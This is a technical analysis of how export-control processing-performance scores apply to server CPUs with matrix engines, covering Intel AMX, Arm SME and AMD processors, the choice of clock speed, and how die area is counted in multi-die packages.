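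Software can also use AMX for formats that the hardware doesn't support. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) emulates FP32 and FP64 matrix multiplication by combining BF16 products. Emulating FP32 doesn't raise the AMX score, despite the longer bit length, because each FP32 multiplication needs several BF16 ones. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and a BF16 number has 8, so full precision takes three BF16 parts per number and up to nine products. Even a program that skipped the three smallest products would reach only about 5.5 TPP per core-gigahertz, a third of the ordinary AMX score.

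### Xeons without AMX

Third-generation Xeon Scalable processors and earlier models do not have AMX. Intel also leaves it out of Xeons built entirely from efficiency cores, such as Sierra Forest and its successor, Clearwater Forest. These cores are smaller, so more fit on a chip. Intel's reference lists only Sapphire Rapids as introducing the basic AMX instructions, but names Sierra Forest separately for other features the two share.

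The product name can be misleading, since Intel sells both Granite Rapids, which has AMX, and Sierra Forest, which does not, as Xeon 6. Core counts can also mislead. Even if an efficiency core had two 512-bit vector units, a processor would need eight such cores to match the score of one AMX core at the same clock speed. Processors with the same core design can also differ in AMX support. Intel used the Golden Cove core in both Sapphire Rapids and desktop processors, but made AMX available only on the server version.

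### Diamond Rapids

Diamond Rapids, which Intel plans to sell as Xeon 7, had not been released as of December 2026. At the Computex trade show, Intel confirmed a 2027 launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 ‘Diamond Rapids’ CPUs officially launching in 2027*. After Intel presented the design at the Hot Chips conference in August, ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) expected it in the second half of 2027.

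In its conference announcement, Intel (2026) promised up to 256 cores and "enhanced" AMX but did not give the number of operations per cycle. The enhancement could be new formats and better data movement. In that case, the constant would stay at 16.384, and 256 cores would add about 4,194 to the processor's TPP for every gigahertz of clock speed. If Intel has instead doubled the multipliers so that a core can start a full tile multiplication every 8 cycles, the constant would rise to 32.768.

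## Peak rates in Arm SME and in CPUs without matrix engines

Intel designs both the AMX instructions and the circuits that run them, so one constant covers every Xeon released with AMX so far. Arm mostly licenses its instruction sets to companies that build their own processors. The specification for the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME) leaves those companies several choices that affect TPP, so two processors that run the same SME instructions can have very different scores.

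### How SME multiplies matrices

A program turns SME on with the SMSTART instruction, which puts the core into streaming mode. The vector registers can be longer in this mode, and Arm calls their length the streaming vector length. On Apple's M4, the first publicly available chip with SME, they go from 128 bits to 512.

SMSTART also enables ZA, a square array that stores results. ZA has as many rows as a streaming register has bytes, so with 512-bit registers it has 64 rows of 64 bytes, or 4,096 bytes. For 32-bit results, software treats it as four 16-by-16 tiles.

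The main SME instruction computes an outer product. In FP32, one register holds 16 values from a column of the first matrix, and another holds 16 values from a row of the second. The unit multiplies every value in one register by every value in the other and adds each of the 256 products to its own running total in a tile. Repeating this for each column and its matching row completes that block of the result matrix.

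With INT8 inputs, the running totals are still 32 bits long, so the tile is still 16 by 16. But each register holds 64 values instead of 16, so each instruction adds four products to each total, or 1,024 multiply-accumulates in all.

Both formats give the same score per instruction:

FP32: 2 × 256 × 32 bits = 16,384

INT8: 2 × 1,024 × 8 bits = 16,384

A unit that starts one of these instructions every cycle has a TPP of 16.384 at 1 GHz, the same as an AMX core, whose tile multiplication does sixteen times as much work but takes sixteen cycles. The TPP for FP64 is half as high, because a 512-bit register holds eight FP64 values and the instruction performs 64 multiply-accumulates.

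### Vector length, issue rate and sharing

Arm allows streaming vector lengths from 128 to 2,048 bits, in powers of two. Doubling the length doubles both sides of a tile, so it quadruples the score:

| Streaming vector length | FP32 multiply-accumulates per instruction | INT8 multiply-accumulates per instruction | TPP per unit at 1 GHz, one instruction per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 16 | 64 | 1.024 |
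| 256 bits | 64 | 256 | 4.096 |
| 512 bits | 256 | 1,024 | 16.384 |
| 1,024 bits | 1,024 | 4,096 | 65.536 |

A designer can also save area by building fewer multipliers, so the unit starts an outer product only every second or fourth cycle. This rate can differ between number formats on the same chip.

Several cores may also share one SME unit. Chen and Chen list one unit for every five performance cores in the M4 Pro, one for all eight cores in MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 phone chip, and one per core in a Kunpeng server processor. The calculation should therefore use unit-gigahertz, the number of matrix units multiplied by their clock speed, instead of core-gigahertz.

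None of this appears in a list of supported instructions, so an exporter needs the designer's figures for all three, or measurements good enough to infer them.

### Measurements of Apple's M4

The M4 is not a server chip, but researchers have measured its SME units in detail. Remke and Breuer (2024), in *Hello SME! Generating Fast Matrix Multiplication Kernels Using the Scalable Matrix Extension*, ran long loops of SME instructions on an iPad Pro. Using one performance core, they measured these rates, which convert to TPP as follows:

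| Input format | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.503 | 64 | 32.2 |
| FP32 | 2.009 | 32 | 64.3 |
| BF16 | 2.010 | 16 | 32.2 |
| INT8 | 4.017 | 8 | 32.1 |

FP32 gives the highest TPP, twice that of INT8. An exporter who calculated TPP only from INT8, the format with the most operations per second, would report half the correct value.

The reason is that the unit issues INT8 and BF16 instructions about half as often as FP32 instructions. Dividing each rate by the operations in one instruction gives about 3.9 billion instructions a second for FP32 and about 2 billion for INT8 and BF16. When Remke and Breuer restricted the FP32 test to a single tile, the rate fell to a quarter, so they infer that each instruction takes four cycles to finish. With four tiles, the unit can therefore start an FP32 instruction every cycle, but it seems to start an INT8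 or BF16 instruction only every two cycles. The M4 reaches the full 16.384 per unit-gigahertz in FP32 but only 8.192 in INT8.

The same tests showed that the cores share their SME units. With ordinary vector instructions, going from one thread to four raised FP32 performance from 113 to 395 billion operations a second. With SME, four threads were no faster than one. A fifth thread raised the total from 1,983 to 2,338 billion, and further threads added nothing. Remke and Breuer suspected that the fifth thread was running on the efficiency cores, which have their own, slower SME unit. They tested this by running one thread on each type of core and giving the slower one proportionately less work. Together they reached 2,371 billion operations a second, almost exactly the sum of their separate rates.

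The M4's SME score is therefore about 76 from two units. Multiplying the single-core result by the four performance cores would give 257.

The mistake is larger on the M4 Pro, which has ten performance cores in two clusters. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications*, measured 2.006 trillion FP32 operations a second with one thread, 4.012 trillion with two and at most 4.195 trillion with more. They conclude that each performance cluster has one fast SME unit and the efficiency cluster has a slower one. *Fast matrix multiplication* (2026) also describes one unit per performance cluster. The highest measured rate gives a TPP of 134, while counting one unit for each of the ten performance cores would give about 642.

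These are measured rates, so the theoretical peaks may be slightly higher. They also exclude the cores' ordinary vector units. On the M4, Remke and Breuer measured 656 billion FP32 operations a second from the vector units of all ten cores, which would add 21 to the TPP, or 28%. Whether to count the vector units matters more here than for AMX, where they add at most 12.5%.

### Arm server processors with and without SME

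Few Arm server processors have SME, and none of the main US vendors' parts does:

| Processor | Cores | SME |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Grace | Arm Neoverse V2 | No |
| NVIDIA Vera | NVIDIA Olympus | No |
| AWS Graviton4 | Arm Neoverse V2 | No |
| AWS Graviton5 | Arm Neoverse V3 | No |
| Arm AGI CPU | Arm Neoverse V3 | No |
| Fujitsu MONAKA (due 2027) | Fujitsu's own | No |
| Huawei Kunpeng 920 72F8 | Huawei's own | Yes, one unit per core |
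| LX2 | Custom Chinese design | Yes, in every core |

Neoverse is Arm's family of server cores, which other companies license for their own chips. The V2 and V3 cores support the second generation of Arm's Scalable Vector Extension (SVE2), but not SME. Arm put its own first SME design into phones, according to xpu.pub's *Arm Reveals Lumex IP for Mobile Clients*. Arm's page on SME2, the current version, describes software that carries over between iOS, iPadOS, macOS and, soon, Android. A later Neoverse core could add SME, so an exporter should check the manual for the specific core.

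The Arm AGI CPU lacks SME, but it is still relevant to export controls because server makers may ship it abroad. Arm (2026) announced it in March as the first data-centre CPU the company has designed itself, with Meta as lead partner. The launch slides, *Mohamed Awad Arm Everywhere Presentation* (Awad, 2026), list Arm AGI CPU servers from Lenovo and Supermicro, whereas AWS keeps Graviton for its own data centres.

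Fujitsu's first MONAKA relies on SVE2. Its planned successor, MONAKA-X, may have SME, but Fujitsu is developing it for a supercomputer that is several years away.

Huawei uses the name Kunpeng 920 for processors with very different arithmetic circuits. Huawei's support page *Kunpeng Hardware* gives the 5250 model two 128-bit vector pipelines per core and 32 FP16 operations per cycle, which is a TPP of 0.512 per core-gigahertz. The newer 7270Z has two 256-bit floating-point units, which by Huawei's formula perform 16 FP64 operations per cycle, for a TPP of 1.024 per core-gigahertz. The 72F8 also has SME. Chen and Chen don't give its vector length or issue rate, but if its SME units have 512-bit vectors and start one INT8 instruction per cycle, its TPP would be 16.384 per core-gigahertz, 32 times that of the 5250.

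### The LX2

The LX2 is the clearest example of how much SME can raise a server CPU's score. It powers LineShine, a supercomputer without GPUs at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen that debuted at number one on the TOP500 list in June 2026. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-die processor with 304 cores at 1.6 GHz and a ZA array of 64 by 64 bytes, which corresponds to a 512-bit streaming vector length.

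The peak rates come from Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). His INT8 figure covers a two-processor node, so the table uses half of it. The number of operations per cycle is based on an assumed clock speed of 1.55 GHz, which fits his figures better than 1.6 GHz.

| Format | Trillion operations per second | Operations per core per cycle | Operations in one outer product | TPP per core at 1 GHz |
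|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 | 128 | 128 | 8.192 |
| FP32 | 120.6 | 256 | 512 | 8.192 |
| FP16 | 241.2 | 512 | 1,024 | 8.192 |
| INT8 | 960 | about 2,048 | 2,048 | 16.384 |

Each core appears to start an INT8 or FP64 outer product every cycle, but an FP32 or FP16 one only every second cycle. On the M4, FP32 runs at full speed and INT8 at half speed. So FP32 determines the M4's score and INT8 determines the other chip's, although the two have the same vector length and broadly the same instructions.

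The LX2 has a unit in every core, which gives it an INT8 score of about 7,680. That is above the 4,800 threshold, where die area no longer matters. An Arm CPU can therefore score as high as a restricted AI chip. But the LX2 is a Chinese design already running in China, and Dongarra could not establish who manufactures it or with what process. No US vendor has announced a similar Arm CPU.

Wang and colleagues put the theoretical peak of the SME units at about four times that of ordinary SVE multiply-accumulate instructions. A quarter of SME's 128 FP64 operations per cycle is 32, the rate expected from two 512-bit vector units. Such units would give a TPP of 2.048 per core-gigahertz, so SME would raise the LX2's INT8 score about eightfold, as AMX does for a Xeon.

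### Arm cores without SME

Most Arm server processors have no matrix engine, but many can run small matrix multiplications on their vector units. The SMMLA instruction multiplies a 2 by 8 matrix of INT8 values by an 8 by 2 matrix, each held in a 128-bit register, and adds the result to a 2 by 2 matrix of 32-bit totals. Each of the four results takes eight multiply-accumulates, so one instruction performs 32.

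BFMMLA does the same with BF16 values, which are twice as long. Its matrices are 2 by 4 and 4 by 2, so it performs 16 multiply-accumulates. Both instructions score twice as much as ordinary vector instructions on a register of the same size:

| Instruction | Format | Multiply-accumulates | TPP per 128-bit pipe at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMLA (multiply-add) | FP32 | 4 | 0.256 |
| SDOT (dot product) | INT8 | 16 | 0.256 |
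| SMMLA | INT8 | 32 | 0.512 |
| BFMMLA | BF16 | 16 | 0.512 |

The last column assumes that each pipe, the channel that carries out vector instructions, starts one instruction per cycle. A Neoverse V2 or V3 core has four 128-bit pipes. If all four can start one instruction per cycle, the core's TPP is 2.048 per core-gigahertz, an eighth of the AMX constant. NVIDIA's Olympus core in Vera has six 128-bit pipes, which would give 3.072. On a core with longer SVE registers, the matrix instructions work on each 128-bit segment separately, so two 256-bit pipes give the same TPP as four 128-bit ones.

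The M4 shows that a core may not complete one BFMMLA instruction per cycle. Remke and Breuer measured 67 billion BF16 operations a second from BFMMLA on a performance core, against 113 billion FP32 operations a second from ordinary multiply-adds. Given the number of operations in each instruction, the core completed BFMMLA about one-seventh as often as the FP32 multiply-add. Its score is about 1.1 with BFMMLA and 3.6 with FP32. Apple had little reason to speed up BFMMLA because the M4 already had SME, and a server core without SME may well run it faster. The rates in the table are therefore upper bounds until the vendor's instruction timings confirm them.

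Older cores may lack the matrix instructions SMMLA and BFMMLA. Huawei's feature list for one 64-core Kunpeng 920 includes the INT8 dot product but neither of these. With two pipes, the dot product gives 0.512 TPP per core-gigahertz, the same as Huawei's FP16 rate.

For an Arm server processor without SME, the core-gigahertz needed to reach each threshold are:

| TPP threshold | Two 128-bit pipes with SMMLA | Four pipes | Six pipes |
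|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1,563 | 781 | 521 |
| 2400 | 2,344 | 1,172 | 781 |
| 4800 | 4,688 | 2,344 | 1,563 |

Even with six pipes, a 100-core processor would have to run at 5.2 GHz to reach 1600.

### AMD EPYC and AVX-512

AMD's EPYC processors use AVX-512, the x86 instructions for 512-bit vectors. The amount of arithmetic a core completes per cycle depends on the width of its circuits as well as its registers.

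The Zen 4 cores in the EPYC 9004 series accept 512-bit instructions but pass each one through 256-bit circuits in two steps. With two multiply pipes, a core completes 64 INT8 multiply-accumulates per cycle. The Zen 5 cores in the EPYC 9005 series have full 512-bit circuits, and each core completes 128 per cycle.

| EPYC series | Multiply pipes per core | INT8 operations per cycle | TPP per core at 1 GHz |
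|---|---|---|---|
| 9004 (Zen 4) | Two, 256 bits wide | 128 | 1.024 |
| 9005 (Zen 5) | Two, 512 bits wide | 256 | 2.048 |

Changing the number format doesn't raise these scores. A Zen 5 core completes 16 FP64 multiply-accumulates per cycle, and 2 × 16 × 64 is again 2,048. The Zen 3 cores in the EPYC 7003 series lack AVX-512, but their two 256-bit pipes give the same 1.024 in FP32 as Zen 4 does in INT8.

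A Zen 5 core therefore scores the same as a Xeon core that uses only its two vector units. AMD can fit more cores into a package, but a 192-core EPYC 9005 would need to run every core at 4.07 GHz to reach a TPP of 1600, which is above the 3.7 GHz maximum boost AMD lists for the Embedded 9965. A 256-core processor with the same vector rate would need only 3.05 GHz.

### The planned x86 matrix extension

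AMD's scores could rise sharply once it adopts the AI Compute Extensions (ACE), the matrix instructions it has defined with Intel. The two companies develop shared x86 features through an advisory group launched in October 2024 (AMD, 2025). They settled on ACE in autumn 2025 and have since published the full specification. According to OC3D's *AMD and Intel confirm “ACE” AI Compute Extensions for x86*, both have committed to supporting it in future CPUs, which should avoid the incompatible variants that hampered AVX-512.

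An ACE instruction performs 1,024 INT8 multiply-accumulates, exactly as many as an SME outer product with 512-bit vectors. The possible scores cover a similarly wide range:

| ACE design | INT8 multiply-accumulates per cycle | TPP per core at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers for one row of results | 64 | 1.024 |
| Multipliers for all sixteen rows | 1,024 | 16.384 |

The smaller design matches a single 512-bit vector unit, so its peak would not exceed that of a Zen 5 core, which has two. With the larger design, a 192-core processor would reach a TPP of 4800 at just 1.53 GHz.

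TweakTown's *AMD and Intel Unveil ACE* reports that ACE has sixteen times the compute density of AVX10, the successor to AVX-512. That ratio is per instruction, so multiplying an EPYC's current score by 16 would overstate the gain. A Zen 5 core can start two vector instructions per cycle, so one full-rate ACE instruction per cycle would increase its peak rate by at most a factor of eight.

Intel's future Xeons may support both AMX and ACE. xpu.pub notes that the specification presents ACE as a "palette", Intel's term for an AMX configuration. If a core ran both kinds of instruction on the same multipliers, its TPP would depend on the faster kind, not the sum of the two rates. HWCooling expects AMD's Zen 7 core to introduce ACE, but AMD has not published the core's ACE issue rate, so its score per gigahertz could fall anywhere in this range.

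## Which clock speed counts

An exporter has to choose a clock speed before calculating a chip's TPP. Vendors publish several for the same chip, and the highest can be almost twice the lowest. The exporter then multiplies the chip's core-gigahertz by a single factor, which is 16.384 for a Xeon with AMX.

### Four clock speeds for one chip

The base clock is the speed a vendor specifies for sustained ordinary work within the chip's power rating. The all-core boost is the highest speed it specifies with every core active. The single-core maximum is the highest speed one core can reach while most of the others are idle. Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists these three speeds as 2.0, 3.2 and 3.9 GHz for Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P. It does not list a fourth speed, the all-core limit while AMX is in use.

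Power and heat account for the gaps. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises more steeply than speed. Phoronix's *Intel Xeon 6980P "Granite Rapids" Linux Benchmarks* lists the 6980P's power rating as 500 watts, which leaves less than 4 watts per core when all 128 are working. When only a few cores are active, each can draw far more. Intel also lists current, temperature and the number of active cores among the limits on boost speeds.

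Clock speed also depends on the type of instruction, because a core that does more arithmetic per cycle uses more power per cycle. According to heise online's *Xeon 600*, Intel's recent workstation processors lower their clock speed when running matrix instructions to keep heat and power within limits. Intel (2025) warns in its Xeon 6 tuning guide that even vector instructions can make some processors run below their rated frequency.

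KitGuru's *Intel's new Xeon 600 processors confirmed to clock up to 4.9GHz* breaks the speeds down by instruction type for the 86-core Xeon 698X, a workstation chip from the same Granite Rapids generation as the 6980P:

| Instructions | Base (GHz) | Boost, many cores active (GHz) | Boost, one core active (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| AVX2 (256-bit vectors) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
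| AVX-512 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| AMX | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

Switching from AVX-512 to AMX multiplies the operations per cycle by eight but lowers the many-core boost clock by a fifth, so the peak rate is 6.4 times as high.

The choice of clock affects this chip's TPP more than almost anything else in the calculation. Its 86 cores have a TPP of 1,550 at the AMX base clock, which is outside 3A090. The TPP rises to 2,818 at the many-core AMX limit, 4,227 at the ordinary many-core boost and 6,763 at the single-core maximum. That last figure is well inside the upper tier.

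Few Xeons have such a complete public list. When Nooraini asked about peak rates on Intel's user forum, John McCalpin, a specialist in processor performance, replied that each processor holds an internal table of minimum and maximum speeds by instruction type and number of active cores. Intel used to publish these tables in its specification updates but stopped after the Skylake and Cascade Lake generations, which predate AMX. The clock speeds on an ordinary product page apply to code without heavy vector or matrix work.

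Measuring speed instead would give a different answer for each chip. McCalpin found a range of almost 13% in results from LINPACK, a standard test of floating-point speed, across 1,736 two-processor servers with the same Xeon model. He attributes such differences to variation between individual chips and says cooling can add to them.

### Testing the candidates against the rule

The technical notes to 3A090 do not specify a clock speed. CSET quotes the most relevant sentence, which requires MacTOPS to be calculated "at its maximum value theoretically possible". The notes also presume that the rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. For an accelerator with a TOPS figure on its data sheet, that largely settles which rate to use. For Xeons, Intel generally publishes operations per cycle and clock speeds separately, so there may be no claimed rate to use.

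The base clock is the hardest to reconcile with this wording. A 6980P can run all its cores faster than its 2.0 GHz base clock on ordinary code, as Intel advertises. An exporter could defend using 2.0 GHz only by showing that AMX work never runs faster than that.

All-core boost fits the formula better, because the formula sums every processing unit on the chip and all-core boost is the highest published speed at which they all run together. But Intel specifies that speed for ordinary code, while nearly all of a Xeon's TPP comes from AMX.

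On technical grounds, the AMX limit is the best choice, because TPP counts multiply-accumulates and the limit is the highest clock speed at which all the cores can perform them on their matrix engines. If the chip's power management never allows 3.2 GHz with every AMX unit busy, it is doubtful that a rate calculated at that speed is "theoretically possible". But an exporter would need to get the limit from Intel, and it may not be fixed. Intel lists an adjustable clock reduction for TMUL, the AMX multiplier, among the overclocking features of its Xeon 600 workstation chips. A buyer who can make that reduction smaller can raise the AMX speed, if the power supply and cooling allow it.

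Multiplying the single-core maximum by the number of cores describes a state that the chip is not designed to enter, although a very literal reader might choose that speed because it is the largest. For the 72-core Xeon 6962P, Supermicro lists an all-core boost of 3.6 GHz and a speed of 4.4 GHz for eight cores under Priority Core Turbo, a feature that Intel (2025) describes as letting four or eight cores reach elevated speeds. Seventy-two cores score 4,247 at 3.6 GHz but would score 5,190 at 4.4 GHz, crossing the 4800 threshold. If eight cores ran at 4.4 GHz and the other 64 at the 2.7 GHz base, the total would be 208 core-gigahertz, less than the 259 at all-core boost.

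CSET uses the all-core boost clock where the vendor publishes it and the base clock otherwise, and it ignores overclocking. This is a sensible way to score hundreds of chips from public data sheets, but it can treat similar chips differently. The 6980P would score 60% higher with a published all-core boost than without one, so a vendor could lower a chip's apparent score by leaving that figure off its data sheet.

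The simplified formula that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in 2023 still leaves exporters to make the largest judgement for a CPU, which is whether to use its base or boost clock speed. The analysts cite this choice as an example of the "subjective calls that BIS has not yet addressed". They ask BIS to set a standard for CPUs, partly so that foundries can screen customers' designs more reliably.

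### The thresholds in core-gigahertz

At the AMX rate, the 1600, 2400 and 4800 thresholds correspond to about 98, 146 and 293 core-gigahertz, so the clock speed needed to reach each one depends on the number of cores:

| AMX cores | Clock for 1600 (GHz) | Clock for 2400 (GHz) | Clock for 4800 (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.05 | 4.58 | 9.16 |
| 64 | 1.53 | 2.29 | 4.58 |
| 96 | 1.02 | 1.53 | 3.05 |
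| 128 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 2.29 |

The choice of clock affects a different threshold at each core count. A 32-core processor can reach 1600 only at boost speeds and cannot realistically reach 4800. A 64-core processor reaches 2400 at 2.29 GHz, which is between typical base and boost clocks, so the choice mostly affects whether it meets that threshold. A 128-core processor passes 2400 at any clock on its product page, so the choice affects only whether it reaches 4800, where density stops mattering.

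### The Xeon 6980P

At its 2.0 GHz base clock, the 6980P has 128 × 2.0 = 256 core-gigahertz. Each core performs 2,048 INT8 operations per cycle, so the chip's peak is:

128 × 2,048 × 2.0 billion = 524.3 trillion operations per second

TPP = 524.3 × 8 bits = 4,194

At the all-core boost of 3.2 GHz, the same calculation gives 838.9 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 6,711.

The 6980P reaches the 4,800 TPP threshold at about 2.29 GHz, only 14% above its base clock. Each additional 0.1 GHz adds about 210 TPP, which takes the chip from 4,614 at 2.2 GHz to 4,823 at 2.3 GHz.

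Neither Supermicro nor Phoronix gives the 6980P's all-core limit under AMX, which would be the most useful clock speed here, but the 698X allows a rough estimate. The 698X's many-core boost falls by a third when AMX is busy, from 3.0 to 2.0 GHz, and the same reduction would take the 6980P from 3.2 to about 2.13 GHz. The 698X's AMX base is 55% of its ordinary base, and the same ratio would put the 6980P's AMX base at 1.1 GHz.

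| Clock for the 6980P | GHz | Core-gigahertz | TPP | Against the 4800 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMX base (estimate) | 1.1 | 141 | 2,307 | Below |
| Base | 2.0 | 256 | 4,194 | Below |
| All-core limit under AMX (estimate) | 2.13 | 273 | 4,474 | Below |
| All-core boost | 3.2 | 410 | 6,711 | Above |
| Single-core maximum, applied to all cores | 3.9 | 499 | 8,179 | Above |

The two estimates come from a chip with fewer cores, a different power budget and a different market, so they could easily be wrong by enough to put the 6980P on the wrong side of the 4800 threshold. An AMX limit only 0.16 GHz higher than the estimate would put it over. Below the threshold, its classification depends on its performance density.

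Based on public figures alone, 6,711 is the most defensible score. To use a lower score, an exporter would need Intel's documentation of the AMX limit and a reason to think buyers cannot raise that limit.

### How the older metric treats clock speed

Exporters have faced a version of this question since 2006, when BIS adopted Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) for computers. APP multiplies each processor's 64-bit floating-point operations per cycle by its frequency and by a weighting factor, which is 0.3 for ordinary CPUs. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) explains the calculation with questions, answers and worked examples.

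The guide reproduces the APP technical notes, which describe the calculating rate as the "maximum value theoretically possible", the same phrase used in 3A090. Its examples use one frequency per processor, such as 2.6 GHz for an AMD Opteron, and do not discuss base and boost clocks. Intel's Turbo Boost arrived two years after the guide, so there was little reason to distinguish the two when it was written.

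Some of the answers are still relevant. If a computer can run in several modes, APP uses the one with the highest score, which suggests that the base clock is not the right one to use. If the buyer can pay extra later to make a computer faster, BIS rates it as shipped, provided that only the manufacturer or its agent can unlock the extra speed. By analogy, a permanent factory limit on AMX speed would lower a chip's score, but a setting that the buyer could change would not.

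The guide's example of NEC's SX-8 supercomputer counts against multiplying the maximum single-core clock speed by the number of cores. Each SX-8 processor has vector and scalar units, but the guide leaves out the scalar peak because using all of both at once is "thought to be nearly impossible". BIS therefore did not always calculate a theoretical maximum by adding every separate maximum. The same reasoning gives some support to using the AMX rate without adding the vector units.

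Vendors' APP tables do not all use the same clock speed. In a compliance sheet for its Core i7-2600 desktop processors, Intel (2012) listed scores at both the base and maximum clocks, but said it would supply only the score at the single-core maximum from then on. For the four-core i7-2600, using the maximum instead of the base clock raised the APP from 0.03264 to 0.03648. Intel calculated the higher score by applying the single-core maximum to all four cores.

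McCalpin worked backwards from Intel's later published export values, which are in billions of 64-bit floating-point operations a second. The value for the Xeon Platinum 8160, 1,075.2, matches 24 cores at 1.4 GHz, the chip's AVX-512 base clock, which is the opposite extreme from the 2012 policy. But the value for the Xeon Platinum 8380 was half what he expected, and the one for the Xeon Gold 5120 seemed to be based on two AVX-512 units per core, although the chip has one. He concluded that Intel's table was not a reliable source of peak rates. On its current export metrics page, last reviewed in September 2026, Intel attributes the calculations to data-sheet specifications without naming a clock. The page covers APP and floating-point rates but not TPP.

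AMD (2026) also publishes APP values without stating the clock, but the clock can be inferred. The 96-core EPYC 9654 has an APP of 1.705. With 16 operations per core per cycle and the 0.3 weighting, that implies 3.7 GHz, its maximum boost. The newer 192-core EPYC 9965 has an APP of 5.391, which at 32 operations per core per cycle implies about 2.92 GHz, between its 2.25 GHz base and 3.7 GHz maximum. AMD may have switched to an all-core speed for AVX-512 code, which would be similar to using the AMX limit for a Xeon, but its document does not explain the figure.

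None of this binds an exporter calculating TPP. The guide interprets the APP formula, which belongs to the controls on computers in Category 4 of the Commerce Control List, while 3A090 is in Category 3 and has its own technical notes. Vendors' tables have even less authority, and both companies disclaim the tables' accuracy. The guide does show how BIS has read the same phrase before, and its answers support using the highest rate at which the whole chip can work at once. For a Xeon, that rate could still be either the all-core boost or the AMX limit.

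## Counting die area in multi-die processors

At its base clock, the Xeon 6980P has a TPP of 4,194, so its classification depends on its performance density. To calculate that density, an exporter has to decide which dies to measure. SemiAccurate's *Intel Launches 8-Channel Granite Rapids as Xeon 6 6700/6500* (2025) describes the largest Granite Rapids package, the type used for the 6980P, as three CPU tiles and two I/O tiles. "Tile" is Intel's word for a die in a multi-die package.

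### Package or die

Under the notes to 3A090, an integrated circuit's TPP is the total for all its processing units, so the 6980P's TPP depends on whether it counts as one integrated circuit or five. BIS has described 3A090 as a control on the performance of a single chip, but "chip" can mean either a die or a package. BIS uses "chip" to mean a single piece of semiconductor in its definition of a monolithic integrated circuit.

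If BIS scored each die separately, the 6980P would fall outside the controls at its base clock. Each compute die would have a third of the processor's total processing performance (TPP), or about 1,398, which is below the lowest threshold.

The rest of the text clearly indicates that the whole package counts as one integrated circuit. A note to 3A090 refers to a list of integrated circuits elsewhere on the Commerce Control List, and that list includes multichip integrated circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines a multichip integrated circuit as two or more monolithic integrated circuits bonded to a common substrate, the sheet of material that carries them. Five dies on one package substrate fit that description. The definition of applicable die area also refers to "logic dies" in the plural, which would make little sense if an integrated circuit could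 have only one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also counts dies together in its January 2025 rule for foundries and packaging companies. One way to show that a chip is not in 3A090.a is to estimate its transistor count, which must include every advanced logic die in the final package. Scoring dies separately would make the thresholds easy to avoid, since a designer could split a restricted accelerator into four dies and mount them side by side.

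A die that leaves the foundry before packaging is itself an integrated circuit, so it could score below 1600 when it ships and later become part of a package that scores over 4000. That risk is one reason for BIS's presumption about foundry exports.

### Two sockets and the Grace Superchip

Because BIS doesn't add up the chips in a server, one with two 6980Ps counts as two chips at 4,194.

A server can itself need a licence because of a single chip inside it. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to exempt computers that contain only one 3A090 chip. The bureau refused, explaining that adding the chip changes the computer's technical characteristics and can bring it under 4A090, the corresponding entry for computers.

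NVIDIA's Grace CPU Superchip is harder to classify. It joins two Grace processors, with 144 cores in total, on one module that NVIDIA sells as a single product. CSET gives it a single score, based on the operations per second that NVIDIA reports for the whole Superchip. However, CSET also counts a circuit board with several AI chips as one product, so its list doesn't show what BIS would treat as one integrated circuit.

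BIS defines a substrate broadly enough that a circuit board might qualify. An exporter could then argue that two processors soldered to the same board form a multichip integrated circuit. The text does not rule out this reading, but the more natural one is that the Superchip is an electronic assembly containing two integrated circuits, because each Grace processor is a complete packaged part and 4A090 covers electronic assemblies separately.

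Whether two processors count as one integrated circuit makes no practical difference for Grace. Its cores have no matrix engine, and all 144 would have to run at about 5.4 GHz to reach a TPP of 1,600. It could matter for a future pair of processors with matrix engines, because combining two identical processors doubles their TPP but leaves their density unchanged. If each had a TPP of 2,500 and an area of 2,000 square millimetres, its density would be 1.25 and it would be outside 3A090 on its own. Counted as one integrated circuit, the pair would have a TPP of 5,000 and be in the upper tier.

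### Which dies count

A logic die counts toward the applicable die area if it is made on a process with non-planar transistors, even if it doesn't contribute to TPP.

The transistor test is usually easy to apply. In a planar transistor, the channel that carries current lies flat in the silicon surface. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin, raised fin with the gate around three sides, and in a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely. FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors are both non-planar. According to Intel's *Foundry 18A Technology Brief* (2026), Intel introduced FinFETs in 2011 and moved to RibbonFET, its gate-all-around design, with the 18A process.

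Even an older process can therefore qualify. Intel makes the 6980P's compute dies on Intel 3 and its I/O dies on the older Intel 7. Futurum Research's *How Intel 18A-P Transistor Breakthroughs Shape Diamond Rapids CPU Design* (2026) lists both as FinFET processes.

The other test is less certain, because the notes to 3A090 don't define "logic die". The table applies both tests to the parts a server processor might contain.

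| Part of the package | Included in the area? | Does the text decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die, non-planar process | Yes, including its cache and disabled cores | Yes |
| I/O die, non-planar process | Probably | Not expressly |
| Any die, planar process | No | Yes |
| Passive bridge or interposer | No | Yes, because it contains no logic |
| Stacked cache die, non-planar process | Probably, at its full area | No |
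| Active base die, non-planar process | Yes, in addition to the dies above it | Largely |
| DRAM, including high-bandwidth memory | No | Yes |
| Control die under a memory stack, non-planar process | Unclear | No |

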